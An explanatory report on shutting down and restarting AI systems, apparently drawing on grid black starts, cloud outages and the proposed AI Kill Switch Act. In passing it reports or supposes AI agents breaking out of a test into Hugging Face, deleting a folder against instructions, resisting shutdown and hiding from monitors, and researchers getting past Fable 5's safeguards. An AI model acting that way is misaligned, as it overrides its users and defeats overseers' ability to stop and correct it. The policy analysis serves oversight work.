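It is hard to tell whether those decisions were right, because a fire that never started leaves no record. Crews can gather some evidence by inspecting the lines afterwards for fallen branches that would have caused a short circuit. An AI developer could similarly check what a suspended agent was about to do, provided the developer had saved the agent's pending actions before stopping it.

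While the shutoffs were still going on, the CPUC said it wanted to reduce both the risk of fires and the risks "that result from power loss", which correspond to the harm and the cost of the cut in the formula. Good warnings reduce the cost by giving customers time to prepare. If they cut the cost of withdrawing the model from $60 million to $30 million, the probability at which withdrawal becomes the best choice would fall from 1.3% to about 0.6%. Gruetzemacher makes the same argument on a larger scale, that officials will be more willing to order a shutdown if food, medicine and power supplies can withstand it. A developer would need a way to reach every customer that didn't depend on the model it was withdrawing, and a status page that could handle all of them at once.

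The CPUC also pressed utilities to reduce the "scope and duration" of later shutoffs. One way is to install more switches, which divide a line into smaller sections. Suppose a line has ten sections with 1,000 customers each, and dangerous winds threaten only the last two. If the only switch is at the substation, the utility has to cut power to all 10,000 customers, but a switch at the head of each section lets it cut off only 2,000 with the same protection against fire.

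In that example the shutoff costs a fifth as much, so it becomes worthwhile at a fifth of the probability. A utility that followed the formula would then cut the power on days when it would previously have taken the risk of leaving it on. Each shutoff would affect fewer people, but shutoffs would happen more often, and customers on the most exposed sections could lose power more often than before.

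## Restarting after a shutdown

How far a shutdown can be reversed depends on the restart. A power grid is hardest to restart after a total blackout because, as FERC explains, most large power stations need electricity to start up. Their pumps, fans and control systems normally run on power from the grid. Operators therefore have to begin with the few generators that can start on their own.

### How a black start works

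Before restarting a power grid, crews find out which lines are damaged, because energising a line that has fallen across a road could kill someone. Operators also open breakers across the network so that the first generator doesn't have to supply a whole city at once.

A self-starting unit, often a hydroelectric plant or a gas turbine with its own diesel generator, sends power to a larger power station along a "cranking path", a stretch of line that operators have separated from the rest of the network. The larger station uses this power to run its pumps and fans, starts up, and can then help start others.

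These generators and lines form an island with its own frequency. Usually one generator adjusts its output to hold the frequency steady while the others share the load. Reconnecting a 10-megawatt group of customers would have no noticeable effect on a 50-gigawatt grid, but on a 100-megawatt island that group takes a tenth of the supply. Operators therefore reconnect customers in small blocks and let the frequency settle after each one.

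Those customers will also use more electricity than they did before the blackout. If 1,000 homes have 3-kilowatt heaters that each run a third of the time, they use about 1 megawatt on an ordinary winter evening. After a night without power, every house is cold, so all the heaters run at once and the homes use 3 megawatts until they warm up. An operator who allowed for only 1 megawatt could black out the island again.

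Operators often build several islands at once and join them as they grow. Before closing the breaker between two islands, they match the voltages and frequencies and wait until the two alternating voltages rise and fall together. If one island runs at 50.0 hertz and the other at 50.1, the voltages line up once every ten seconds. Closing the breaker at the wrong moment would send a damaging surge through both islands.

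### South Australia, September 2016

On 28 September 2016, tornadoes damaged three transmission lines in South Australia, and at 4:18 p.m. the whole state lost power. The market operator, AEMO, had contracted two power stations, Quarantine and Mintaro, to help restart the grid. Neither delivered what its contract required, according to AEMO's *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017).

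At Quarantine, a small generator was supposed to start a larger one, which would then supply other power stations. The small one started, but a breaker tripped when the network company, ElectraNet, tried to connect the two. Three attempts to close the breaker used up the stored energy that operates it, and a crew had to visit the site.

The same service had passed its tests because ElectraNet had used a different switching sequence for them. In the tests, staff connected the two units first and then started the small one, so the voltage in the larger unit's transformers rose gradually. During the blackout, they brought the small unit to full voltage before connecting it, and the rush of current tripped the breaker. AEMO had copies of both procedures, but the staff involved in the tests didn't know the two differed.

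At Mintaro, the emergency diesel generator ran for five seconds before an electrical fault, probably caused by lightning, wrecked it. This failure caused no delay, because Mintaro was too small to restart the state's large generators by itself.

Most of the early power came from the neighbouring state of Victoria, which had not blacked out. At 4:30 p.m., AEMO had decided to prepare that route at the same time as the one from Quarantine. The connection reached the large power stations at Torrens Island at 6:28 p.m., and the first customers had power by 7. AEMO estimates that the Torrens Island generators could have begun restarting about an hour earlier if the black start at Quarantine had worked. The delay was fairly short because AEMO had prepared both routes.

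Operators also had to wait for supply before reconnecting customers. At about 8:40 p.m. they paused for half an hour because the link to Victoria was carrying 100 megawatts more than its 300-megawatt limit. By midnight they had restored 80 to 90% of the demand that the undamaged network could serve.

Port Lincoln lost power a second time. Its three generators had passed test runs the day before the storm and restored power at 7:15 p.m. Two of them tripped shortly before 1 a.m. after rain, wind and lightning, and the third could not hold the frequency steady alone. The town was not reconnected to the main grid until the evening of 30 September.

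### Restart units in Texas

Texas has only limited links to neighbouring grids, so it depends more heavily on its own restart units. During the winter storm of February 2021, 82% of its black-start units and the "next-start" units they were meant to start were unavailable, according to Texas RE (2024), the state's reliability body. Load shedding kept the grid from collapsing, so there was no test of whether the remaining 18% could have restarted it.

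After the storm, federal and regional staff examined the restart plans with nine Texas electricity and gas companies. FERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) reports that the grid operator had confirmed through simulations that it had enough restart units. Those simulations assumed an uninterrupted supply of natural gas, which most of the units burn. The storm had shown that gas production depends partly on electricity, so a blackout could cut off the fuel needed to restart the grid.

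Some of the units can also burn oil, and some owners store enough on site to run at full output for 72 to 96 hours. The study recommends tests in which these units start entirely on the backup fuel. The required test ends once the unit has energised a dead section of a substation, but the study favours longer tests that go on to energise the line and the next power station. South Australia's restart failed just after the first unit had started, a stage that the shorter test does not cover.

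The problem extends beyond Texas. According to NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025), more than 150 designated restart units, with a combined capacity of about 19,000 megawatts, had outages during a storm in December 2022. The storm lasted several days, so the units may not all have been out at once. But 119 of them burned natural gas, which suggests that a single cause could disable many of them together.

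NERC wants restart plans to distinguish critical customers, such as hospitals, from equipment that is critical to the restoration, such as a gas compressor that feeds a restart unit. The compressor may need power before a hospital does, because the hospital's supply depends on it.

### Spain and Portugal, hour by hour

The Iberian grid collapse of 28 April 2025 fully tested restart plans in Spain and Portugal. The times below come from PAC World, Power Peak Digest and Red Eléctrica (2025).

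| Local time | What operators had restored |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | Nothing: both grids have just collapsed |
| 13:04 | The link from Morocco to Spain |
| 13:35 | The eastern link from France to Spain |
| 15:30 | Eight black-start islands in Spain |
| 16:11 | The first island in Portugal |
| About 17:00 | Supply to parts of ten Spanish regions |
| 17:26 | The second island in Portugal |
| 18:36 | The first line between Spain and Portugal |
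| 00:22 | All of Portugal's transmission grid |
| About 04:00 | All of Spain's transmission grid |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish demand |

Spain started with power from France and Morocco and added black starts later, while Portugal began with black starts at two power stations, according to ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). Portugal had little choice, because its only land neighbour was also without power. Industrial News' *Power being restored to Portugal and Spain* identifies the stations as Castelo de Bode and the gas-fired Tapada do Outeiro. Portugal took more than three and a half hours to establish its first island of restored grid, whereas Spain had outside power within about half an hour.

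heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that some black-start units failed to start and that several local network companies and large users had trouble communicating. It adds that experts still regarded the recovery as a great success, given the scale of the blackout. Compulsory tests every three years, or after significant changes to a unit's protection or voltage controls, are among the remedies that Digital Substation lists. Such tests would catch a fault like Quarantine's only if staff followed the same procedure that they would use in a real blackout.

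### Why computers stay down after the fault is gone

Large computing services can remain unusable after engineers have fixed the original fault. Researchers call this a metastable failure. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic, overloads the system, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger has passed.

The loop often consists of programs automatically retrying queries that got no answer in time. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a system that normally handles up to 300 queries a second and receives 280. Once the system is so slow that every query times out, the programs send each query a second time and the load rises to 560. The servers then spend much of their time on queries whose senders have stopped waiting, so answers stay late and the retries continue.

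In that example, the original traffic would have to fall below 150 queries a second before the system could catch up, since each query arrives twice. If programs retried each query three times, the original traffic would have to fall below 75, a quarter of what the system can normally handle.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) models a "safe" surge, after which congestion clears, and an "unsafe" one, after which retries sustain the congestion. It sorts metastable failures into four classes, by whether the trigger adds work or removes capacity and whether the feedback loop adds work or removes capacity. A shutdown could supply both kinds of trigger, because it first removes capacity and then releases a burst of delayed work when service resumes.

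*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls metastable failures rare but "a surprisingly common culprit in widely reported outages". *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a study of 22 such failures at 11 organisations, in which retries were the most common feedback loop, appearing in more than half of the cases. At least four of the 15 major outages over a decade at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, were metastable.

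### The AWS outage of October 2025

Many AWS services depend on a database called DynamoDB. On the night of 19 October 2025, two automated programs were updating the database's internet address records in northern Virginia. One ran slowly and overwrote the newest record with an old one, which a clean-up routine then deleted. This left the address blank, so other programs could no longer find the database. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* dates the start to 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers had restored the records by 2:25 a.m., and customers could reconnect by 2:40.

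Customers could not reliably start new virtual machines, the computers they rent from AWS, until 1:50 p.m., about 11 hours later. The system that manages AWS's physical servers holds a "lease" on each one and renews it through a check every few minutes. These checks depend on the DynamoDB database, so the leases gradually expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the system had so many leases to renew that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue.

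AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for ending it. After trying several remedies, they limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting selected machines in the management system, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

New virtual machines could now start, but many had no network connection because the system that configures connections had its own backlog and did not recover until 10:36 a.m. An automatic health checker was testing machines before their connections were ready, so it failed them, passed them on a later check, and repeatedly removed working equipment from service. Engineers turned off part of this automation at 9:36 a.m., began to relax the limits on customers' requests at 11:23 a.m., and turned the automation back on at 2:09 p.m.

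The engineers also had to repair some of their own tools before they could repair much else. Customers had trouble signing in and could not open support cases for the first few hours. An AI developer would need a few systems that work when everything else is down, including staff logins, logs and a way to contact customers, just as a black start needs self-starting generators.

Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout. This is a good reason for a developer to refuse requests at the gateway and leave the model loaded on its servers, if refusing requests is enough to contain the harm.

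### CrowdStrike and repair by hand

A central fix may not reach computers that have already failed. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers. The update was live for just over an hour and a quarter and crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

Withdrawing the update kept it from reaching more machines, but many that already had it were restarting endlessly. *CrowdStrike failure* describes long recovery instructions that included manual reboots. If every machine had needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, the repairs would have taken two million hours, or 50 weeks for a thousand technicians working 40 hours a week.

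In practice, some machines could recover automatically, and many organisations could repair their own machines at the same time. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so this was close to a full recovery.

The grid disturbance of 2019 left some British trains locked up, which delayed their restart. An AI developer could face a similar delay if its shutdown locked up customers' software or deleted their keys. Before using a control in an emergency, the developer should know whether it can undo the effects from its own offices.

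### Clearing the backlog

Even a perfect restart leaves a backlog. If a service normally runs at 80% of capacity and stops for six hours, it misses work that would take 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 hours at full capacity. After the restart, new requests again take up 80% of capacity, which leaves 20% for the backlog. If all the missed work returns, clearing it takes 4.8 ÷ 0.2 = 24 hours.

The general formula is hours of outage × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation), and it rises steeply for busy services.

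| Normal utilisation | Time to clear a six-hour outage |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 hours |
| 80% | 24 hours |
| 90% | 54 hours |
| 95% | 114 hours |

Less work may return in practice. Someone who wanted a recipe at noon probably won't ask for it at six, but an insurer will still have to pay nearly all of its unpaid claims. If half of the missed work returns, the 80% service clears its backlog in 12 hours.

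A cautious restart can make the backlog worse. If the developer brings back half its servers but readmits every customer, new work arrives at 80% of normal capacity while the service can handle only 50%. The queue then grows by 18 minutes' worth of full-capacity work every hour. To avoid this, the developer should readmit only as many customers as the servers can handle while also clearing the backlog, and tell the other customers' programs when to try again.

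The developer also has to choose which work to do first. During its recovery, AWS held back queued jobs in one service to let through requests that someone was waiting on. It cleared the queued jobs later the same day.

### Conditions for readmitting an AI system

American grid companies must write their restart plans in advance. According to FERC, a plan must identify the units that start first, the paths to the next ones, the acceptable limits on voltage and frequency, and the process for returning to normal control. An AI developer could prepare a similar plan for restarting a model it has stopped for misbehaving. The plan would need more checks than one for an ordinary outage, because the model might cause harm again once it is running.

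Engineers have to save the evidence first, because restarting a server erases its memory. Besides the protected logs, they need a copy of the agent's pending actions and, where possible, of the affected servers' memory. They could also set those servers aside and restart the rest. If setting them aside removed 2% of capacity in the example above, clearing the backlog would take about 27 hours instead of 24, a short delay that would allow a proper investigation.

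Engineers should then look for the cause, but finding it may take weeks. In South Australia, AEMO ended the blackout emergency after about 26 hours, before it knew that the original cause was gone. On 3 October it began limiting the output of a group of wind farms, and kept the limits until the owners changed the settings that had made the farms reduce power. An AI developer could similarly resume service without the tool or permission involved in the incident.

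Engineers should also check the software and model weights against a trusted copy. They can do this by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from the whole file. Changing even one number in the weights changes the hash. The developer should record the correct hash when it releases the model and store it where nobody can alter it using credentials from the affected system. A matching hash confirms only that the file is unchanged, so this check won't detect a fault that arose during training, because the trusted copy has it too.

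Every credential the agent could have read needs replacing, including those it apparently never used. The system that issues credentials has to pass checks first, or an intruder who still controls it could collect the new ones.

The developer can then readmit users in stages.

| Stage | What returns | Test before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No customers: engineers replay the requests that caused the fault, with the model's tools disconnected | The fault does not recur |
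| 2 | A small share of low-risk work, from customers who have agreed to take part | Reviewers find no recurrence in a fixed number of requests |
| 3 | Urgent uses whose fallbacks are weak | Answers are accurate and arrive on time |
| 4 | Everyone else, in blocks | The queue shrinks after each block |
| 5 | Payments and other actions that are hard to reverse, without extra checks | No recurrence over an agreed period |

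Urgent customers come third because the earliest users face the greatest risk. A hospital that is managing by hand may be safer waiting a few hours than being among the first to test a repaired system. If its manual process is about to fail, the developer might restore its access sooner, with a person checking every answer.

The size of the trial in stage 2 determines which faults reviewers can find. If a fault affects one request in 1,000, they need about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it. On a service that handles a million requests a day, a 1% trial would reach that number in about seven hours. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 would need 300,000 requests, or a month of the same trial. Few customers would wait that long, so the developer has to keep monitoring for rare faults after everyone has returned and be ready to stop again.

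Before an incident, the developer should name the person who will decide when the system passes each test, and write down the criteria. The choice is hard to make fairly afterwards, when customers are complaining and the company is losing money. AEMO had written criteria for ending a blackout emergency. It had to stop all forced load shedding, clear the last block of customers for reconnection, and expect conditions to keep improving. It announced that these criteria had been met on 29 September, while storm damage still left some customers without power.

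AEMO treated the return to normal trading as a separate decision. The state's electricity market stayed suspended until 11 October, at first because AEMO couldn't be sure the cause was gone, and then because the state government ordered it. An AI developer could likewise have one person declare the service safe to use under restrictions, and hold a later review to decide when to lift them.

### What a restart cannot bring back

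Agents that stop in the middle of a task leave work partly done. The number of unfinished tasks is roughly the rate at which tasks start multiplied by how long each one takes. An agent system that handles 600 two-minute claims a day, spread evenly around the clock, will usually have about one in progress. If each claim took ten hours, 250 would be in progress. Shutdowns will therefore leave more unfinished tasks as companies give agents longer jobs.

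After the restart, an agent may not know whether an interrupted payment went through. Repeating it could pay someone twice, and skipping it could leave them unpaid. One remedy is to give each payment a unique reference number before sending it, so that the bank can reject duplicates. For actions without such a number, staff have to compare the agent's records with the other company's. If the fault isn't dangerous, the operator can avoid many of these problems by refusing new tasks and letting current ones finish before the shutdown.

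Restarting may also lose some records. AWS cleared its congestion by restarting machines and emptying their queues, which worked because the system could create new lease requests. If a queue holds the only copy of customers' jobs, emptying it deletes those jobs. Restoring a database from a backup loses any valid records added since the backup was made. If an agent corrupted some records on Monday and the insurer goes back to Sunday's copy, it loses everything its clerks entered correctly on Monday.

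Other losses do not appear in anyone's records. During the AWS outage, people ringing companies that used its call-centre service heard busy tones, error messages or silence. AWS promised to fill in the missing data on those companies' dashboards by 28 October, but it could not recover the failed calls.

Customers who switch to another supplier during a shutdown may stay there, especially if they had to rewrite their software to switch. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that withdrawing a model costs $60 million in disruption, and that the developer also expects to lose $100 million in revenue from customers who leave for good. Most of that revenue would go to rival companies, so the loss falls mainly on the developer, not on society. But a developer that counts it will withdraw the model only when the probability of harm reaches about 3.5%, instead of 1.3%.

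## Who may order a shutdown, and who must carry it out

On a power grid, a single operator can order a utility to cut power to part of a city, and the utility must comply. In most of North America, that operator works for the region's reliability coordinator. NERC's standards require utilities, power stations and local network companies to follow the coordinator's instructions unless doing so is physically impossible, would endanger people or equipment, or would break the law. A company that can't comply must tell the coordinator. Operators must pass an exam before they start the job, and they don't need a manager's permission to order a cut.

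Whoever receives an order by telephone repeats it back, and the person who gave it confirms that the recipient has understood. The recipient still makes some decisions. During the Texas storm of 2021, ERCOT knew the size of the shortage and told each utility how many megawatts to cut. Each utility chose which feeders to disconnect, because it knew where the hospitals were.

Reliability standards were voluntary during the 2003 blackout. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 made them enforceable, and since June 2007 companies that break one have risked fines, at first of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In February 2008 an engineer at Florida Power & Light disabled two levels of relay protection while examining a faulty switch at a Miami substation. A short circuit then cut power to hundreds of thousands of customers, and the company agreed to pay $25 million.

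Utilities also practise through GridEx, an exercise that NERC has run every two years since 2011. Power companies and government agencies respond from their own offices to a simulated attack on the grid. A drill can reveal an out-of-date telephone number, or two companies that each expect the other to act, without cutting off anyone's power.

An operator who cuts off a district also needs some assurance that nobody will sue or fire them for it. The Task Force that investigated the 2003 blackout recommended protecting operators who shed load under approved guidelines, and courts have often protected the companies too. In 1985, New York's highest court ruled that Julius Strauss, a tenant who fell on his building's unlit stairs during the 1977 blackout, could not sue the utility, Consolidated Edison, partly because the court wanted to avoid unlimited liability. The Texas Supreme Court held in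 2023 that ERCOT has governmental immunity. The same year, California's Supreme Court barred a claim for losses during PG&E's 2019 shutoffs, although the customers argued that the company's poor maintenance had made the shutoffs necessary.

People who lose power in a deliberate cut usually bear much of the resulting loss. This makes operators more willing to act, but it also gives them less reason to avoid needless cuts. Fines and public inquiries have to make up for this.

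### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

No American official has a comparable power over AI models. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it used export controls, which Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, calls "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies". On 23 July Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced an alternative in the House, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), as H.R. 9917. Lieu's office has published a draft of the bill dated 13 July.

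The draft would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It would apply to AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices. A company would have duties under the draft only if it runs such a system, gives outsiders access to it, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

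Those thresholds leave out some companies that a regulator might worry about. A developer that earned $50 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would have no duties until January 2028. If cloud prices halved, the computing cost of a system could drop from $150 million to $75 million, which would put it outside the law unless CISA specified which date's prices to use. CISA would have to update the definitions within 90 days and every year afterwards, so it could correct some of these problems by rule.

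It is less clear how the law would apply to models that a developer uses only internally. A company that gives no outsider access to any of its models would not be covered at all. If a company sells one model and keeps a stronger one for itself, its lawyers could argue that the stronger one is a separate technology outside the law. CISA could reply that the duties extend to any "covered technology of such covered entity", released or not. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that the agent in the Hugging Face case combined OpenAI's GPT with a model the company had not yet released, so the argument would have arisen there.

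The draft uses O'Brien and colleagues' phrase "deployment corrections". But most of the graded measures are only options that CISA must consider when it writes its rule.

| Abilities the rule must require | Abilities CISA must consider requiring |
|---|---|
| Stop the model from producing outputs | Slow the model, or limit its users or chips |
| End users' access | Disable or restrict one capability |
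| Suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use | Suspend the model |
| Shut the model down | Move dependent work to a backup or an earlier version |

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) lists throttling among the abilities that developers would have to maintain. But throttling appears only in the right-hand column of the draft, so a developer could meet the minimum with a master switch and a way to ban accounts. The 2025 rollback of GPT-4o needed an ability from that column.

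CISA must also consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. It could require everything in the table. It would have 90 days to write the binding rule but 180 to publish voluntary standards for shutting a model down, so developers might have to build the shutdown mechanism before they saw the standards.

### When officials could order a shutdown

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The draft lists four kinds:

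- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- concealment by the system from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The word "occurred" limits the power considerably. In the earlier example, a 2% chance of a $10 billion loss justified withdrawing a model from everyone, but under the draft even a 50% chance would not let the Secretary order the withdrawal. The graded measures would apply sooner, on "evidence of a credible risk", but they concern what a developer must be able to do, not what the Secretary may order.

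The limit may be looser than it looks because loss of control is defined so broadly. An agent that deletes a folder its user told it to leave alone is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. That incident could then serve as grounds for an order prompted by a much larger danger. Developers would find it hard to predict when the power applied.

The draft also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". In a statement quoted by Roll Call, OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in "occurred during an internal evaluation", so it could claim the exclusion for everything its agent did. The Secretary could answer that the draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agent had left. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing". Adding a sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a system affects computers outside the test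 would settle the matter.

| Incident | Could the Secretary order a shutdown? |
|---|---|
| Researchers get past Fable 5's safeguards, June 2026 | Probably not: officials feared misuse, and the model was doing what its users asked |
| OpenAI's agent breaks into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Disputable, because it began in a test |
| A faulty update makes 500 insurers pay claims twice | Yes, once the losses reach $100 million, if not before |
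| A mid-sized firm loses control of a model it licensed and modified | Probably not: the firm doesn't sell access or earn $500 million from the model |
| A thief runs a copy of the weights | An order to the developer would not reach the copy |

If each of the 500 insurers lost $12,000 an hour, the total would pass $100 million in about 17 hours. The mid-sized firm comes from the scenario that Colgan and colleagues based their white paper on.

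Lieu's office writes that the bill addresses the problems behind both the June and July incidents, but this seems doubtful for June. The draft would make developers able to suspend any account or pattern of use that the Secretary identifies as a risk, which is close to what officials wanted in June. However, it gives no one the power to order the suspension before an incident.

### Obeying, contesting and ending an order

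A developer that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records a system produces as it runs), notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance by audit, inspection or other means. Preserving the weights keeps the shutdown reversible. The notice comes after the order, so customers get no time to prepare. No one has to warn the people who depend on those customers, such as an insurer's policyholders.

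The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A developer that waited the full 48 hours could therefore be offline for a week before hearing anything. The developer could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days of the order. The draft gives these rights only to the company under the order, so a hospital that had lost access to the model could not use them.

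An order would have no expiry date, and the draft sets no criteria for lifting it, unlike AEMO, which has written criteria for ending a blackout emergency. A developer that had repaired its model would have to persuade the Secretary to withdraw the order, and if its first petition had already failed, the Secretary would have no deadline for answering later requests. Congress could make each order lapse after 72 hours unless the Secretary renewed it with written reasons, so that an order issued on a false alarm would end by default.

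A developer would face fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. The larger fine comes to at most $7.3 billion a year, so the owner of a model that earned more than that would lose less by paying than by obeying, although the Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to go to court.

A clause near the end of the draft weakens the duty to keep the shutdown control working. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A developer whose shutdown control failed in an emergency might therefore avoid a fine by repairing it afterward. Drills would find such defects sooner, but the draft doesn't require any, and CISA's audits would begin only after a developer had reported carrying out an order.

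Lieu told CNBC on 6 August that Congress should pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Other American proposals

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the developer decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can stop. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). His objection does not show how many senators would vote for the bill.

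Five days later, IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reported on the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler. It calls for national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and company networks. The bill focuses on where agents operate, whereas Lieu and Moran focus on developers. This approach suits narrow shutdowns, because a network's owner can often block an agent without knowing who made it. Feldgoise and colleagues also count a Senate bill, S. 5417, and one from Representative Kean among the kill-switch proposals.

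Other bills would supply information that a shutdown order depends on. Moran introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, and Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have a broader FRONTIER AI Act, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act also requires reports, but allows up to 15 days. A fast-moving agent can do its damage within hours, so a report on day 15 will usually be too late to shape the first response.

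In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" and to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when they did so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A narrower law, SB 53, followed in 2025. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. On 18 September 2026 Newsom issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch, one of the measures Feldgoise and colleagues list. A governor's executive order mainly directs state agencies, so requiring developers to build the switch would probably take a new law.

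Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that states have a political opening, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens unless Congress acts. A state could reasonably set rules for reporting, drills and backups. State shutdown orders raise more problems, because a developer that can't tell where all its users are may have to withdraw a model everywhere to comply with one state's order. Fifty officials with the power to order a shutdown would also produce more false alarms than one.

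### Powers in Europe, Britain and China

The European Union already has a slower version of the power that Lieu and Moran are asking for. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $300 million. The American draft's maximum fine for disobeying an order would reach that amount in 15 days.

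Unlike the American draft, the European law does not require an incident to have happened first. But its procedure starts with requests for information, evaluations and possibly a "structured dialogue" with the company, which may suit a model with a known weakness but would be far too slow for an agent that is emptying accounts.

The AI Act also contains one of the few legal descriptions of how an AI system should stop. People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to halt it "in a safe state", a requirement that an agent stopped halfway through a payment would not meet.

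*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The quotation in the headline expresses the argument that a country that stops its own systems remains exposed to more powerful ones built in the United States. This argument is good if the danger is a system running on American servers, but weaker if it is a faulty model in a British hospital or an agent on rented machines near London, because British officials could stop either without American help.

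China's rules on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, let regulators order a provider to suspend a service if a violation is serious or the provider refuses to correct it. In 2025 the State Council added AI safety to its national emergency plan, which also covers hazards such as epidemics and cyberattacks. The suspension power is broad, but it applies only to violations, and a model can do a lot of damage without its provider breaking a rule.

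### The case for public power

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act cite two gaps. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, one of the groups that Lieu's office quotes, points out that no law guarantees that a developer can shut down its own system. Lieu adds that in June the government had "no defined risk thresholds, no graduated options". Both men are right, but the draft only partly fills the second gap.

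Another reason is that a developer that expects to pay for only part of the harm its model causes will wait longer than society would want before withdrawing it. Kennedy's bill would leave that decision with the developer. An official has no revenue to lose and may hear about incidents at other companies that the developer doesn't know about.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that control would be good for business: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." On this view, developers who can stop their agents will be able to sell them for riskier work. This may be partly true, but developers would need less pressure from Congress to build reliable switches if customers paid well for them.

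Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. People who favour an off switch in general may feel differently when it stops the software they use at work.

DW makes the more practical criticism that the Act, even if passed, will rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. The draft provides for fines and court action against a company that refuses, but no way to carry out a shutdown without its cooperation. If the developer had lost control of its own systems, the cloud company, the data centre's owner and the network carriers would have to act, but most of them would have no duties under the draft. A cloud company might be covered if it earned enough from selling access to the model.

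### Error, abuse, speech and competition

In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, who describe themselves as lawyers and technologists, argue that a mandatory switch would not fix the problem its supporters fear and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They prefer rules on testing, secure design and resilience.

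One such danger is that an attacker could steal a control that can stop a model for every hospital and bank, and use it to cause the outage that officials were trying to avoid. The control could also cause an outage by accident, as CrowdStrike's update did in 2024. But developers already have such controls, since Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 in an evening. The draft would make more companies keep them and would let an outside party order their use. Requiring two people in different organisations to confirm a worldwide stop would reduce the risk of theft but add some delay.

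Refineries and chemical plants have long had emergency shutdown systems, as Feldgoise and colleagues mention, so a stop control is not reckless in itself. But each of those systems halts only one plant, which engineers design to survive the halt. Bambauer and Nguyen want testing and resilience instead of a switch, but these would also make a switch safe to use.

Paul objected in the Senate to the proposal's breadth. He asked, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" and proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could mean further delay. The thresholds in the Lieu and Moran draft would exempt most companies that make prescribing software, since they would rarely earn $500 million from a covered model. But if their software runs on such a model, an order to the model's developer would still shut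 the software off.

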